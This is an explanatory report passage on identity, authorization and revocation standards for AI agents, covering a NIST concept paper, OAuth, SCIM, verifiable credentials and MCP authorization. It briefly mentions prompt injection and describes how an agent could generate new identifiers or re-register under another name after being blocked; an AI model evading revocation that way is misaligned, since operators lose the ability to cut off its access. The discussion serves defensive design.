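The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. The work would take place at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out the idea in February, with comments due by 2 April.

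Their questions fall into six groups: general uses and risks, identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing, and prompt injection, which is the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads. Several bear on the company's problem:

- Should an agent's identity data stay fixed or change with each task?
- Should its identity be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries?
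- How can an operator limit an agent's permissions if nobody can fully predict what it will need to do?
- Can permissions change automatically when an agent gains new tools or data?
- After a successful prompt injection, what can reduce the damage?

The paper mentions revocation directly in only two places. One is a question about how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The other is a list of relevant standards, which includes SCIM as a possible way to revoke an agent's identity. SCIM lets one system create, change and remove accounts in others, so the company could use it to remove C's account at several services from one place. But removing an account does not necessarily cancel tokens that a service has already issued, and the paper does not discuss this.

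The list includes OAuth and its extensions, SPIFFE and MCP, but not Shared Signals. Adding Shared Signals would make the demonstration more useful, because the project could then measure how long a revocation takes to reach several commercial products. The list also includes Next Generation Access Control, a permissions standard that supports policy changes triggered by events and might serve a similar purpose inside one organisation.

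Booth and colleagues also plan to apply NISTIR 8587, NIST's report on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse. All three occurred in the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

One proposed use is software development and deployment, which is C's job. The first phase would focus on agents inside an enterprise, where the operator has more control, and would exclude external agents from untrusted sources. It might therefore help the company more than D's hosting provider, which has to decide how far to trust other organisations' agents.

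NIST's web page for *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) still marked the paper as a draft in June. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, is due to explain there what NIST learned from the responses and how they shaped the planned project.

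The February paper mentioned a draft project description and a call for collaborators as possible next steps. The final product would be a practice guide detailing a working example. Companies that need to revoke an agent's access this year will have to do so without the guide, though NIST intends to release material in stages.

### Three approaches to agent identity

Many of the competing drafts come from a disagreement about whether agents need new standards. One camp wants to reuse existing standards, another wants protocols designed for agents, and a third wants identifiers that do not depend on a central issuer.

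Lombardo says the field already has the standards it needs but lacks instructions for putting them together, which Lombardo calls an "assembly gap." The AIMS draft warns that separate efforts may produce systems that don't work with one another. South fears a similar result if vendors develop their own identity systems, because each would have its own security weaknesses and need its own integration. Each system would also need its own procedure for revoking access, which would slow an operator down during an incident.

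The argument is stronger within one company, where the same issuer and services can handle both agents and ordinary programs, than across companies. Reece argues that existing mechanisms were designed for one trust domain and a small number of delegations. Sweeney also prefers to combine existing standards, but lists seven gaps in them. One is that no standard requires every delegation derived from a withdrawn one to be revoked immediately. Closing that gap would require somebody to specify what each issuer and service must do, not just better instructions.

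Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth standard, told the June meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation for what agents need. He is developing an alternative, AAuth, which he said had three deployments and four more on the way. He was not sure whether it had gained traction, and he still thought OAuth extensions were useful for systems that needed only small changes.

A new protocol could require fast revocation from the start because it would not have to accommodate older services. But many services would support only the old protocol for years. During that time, C might hold both an AAuth credential and an OAuth token for similar permissions, and the company would have to cancel both. Kasselman told the same meeting that replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade, and suggested separating short-term repairs to OAuth from longer-term redesign. On that timescale, the first two camps'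 approaches need not conflict.

**Decentralised identifiers.** A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner can create without a central authority and that is tied to a cryptographic key. Organisations can then sign verifiable credentials, which state what the holder is or may do. The company could sign one that allows C to redirect traffic for the catalogue site, and D could check it without contacting the company.

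SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), one of the responses to NIST, argues for this approach. SpruceID says that requiring a person to approve a new OAuth connection for each agent interaction causes unnecessary friction. It also says that OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM do not fully provide portable permissions, delegation chains or offline checks. SpruceID sells software for verifiable credentials, so it has an interest in NIST's choice.

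SpruceID's proposal separates a permanent identity, used for accountability, from temporary permissions for each task. This suits revocation well, because the company could withdraw C's permissions while keeping C's name in the logs. The proposal uses status lists to cancel permissions before they expire, so a service that checks credentials offline would not see a cancellation until it downloaded a new list.

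Agents are harder to block when they create their own identifiers. In Sweeney's design, an agent generates a key when it starts and derives its identifier from that key. The delegation server must not reject an identifier merely because it is new, and agents should normally create a new key for each session. If the company blocked A's identifier, A could make another within seconds, so the company would have to withdraw A's permissions and prevent the new identifier from getting any. The server may, however, require a user to approve particular agents or their operators before it issues a token.

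Work on this approach also goes on outside the IETF. In April 2026, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group heard a presentation of MCP-I, a proposed framework for agents' identity, delegation and accountability, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

SpruceID suggests that NIST compare OAuth delegation with permissions based on verifiable credentials in one demonstration, and measure how each affects scalability, security and the work of running the system. It would be useful to measure revocation delay too. Under either approach, a verifier with an old copy of the permissions will still accept the agent after revocation, so the three camps may differ less in revocation speed than one would expect from their arguments.

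### MCP authorization and the remaining API keys

MCP spread quickly before its security was settled. South reports that MCP's first design had no authentication, and that developers added it after user feedback. They chose OAuth 2.1 with PKCE, which stops an attacker from using an authorisation code intercepted during login. The specification recommends that tool servers leave authentication and authorisation decisions to a separate issuer, so an operator can block C in one place.

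Registration was a weaker point because MCP relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets any client register with a server and receive credentials. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients. Where registration is open, an agent whose client credentials have been cancelled could register again under another name. It would still need someone to grant it access, but a service that only kept a list of blocked clients would not recognise it. A newer method, in which a client's identifier points to a published description of the client, was emerging in the OAuth group in 2026.

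Changes to MCP follow a different process from the IETF's. Carleton told the June meeting that the project publishes its priorities and requires a maintainer to sponsor each proposal. This makes it easier to turn down proposals but gives a small group more control over what the protocol includes.

Many tool servers do not use OAuth. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites a 2025 analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. None of the OAuth standards in the table would help with static keys. The operator has to cancel each key at the service that issued it.

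The figures are a rough guide at best. They are based on published code, so an abandoned server counts as much as one with thousands of users, and servers that companies built privately are left out. They also predate the July 2026 edition of MCP. MCP's authorisation rules are optional, so a low share of servers using OAuth does not mean that the others break those rules.

The 8.5% also says nothing about revocation, because a server that uses OAuth may still accept a revoked token until it expires.
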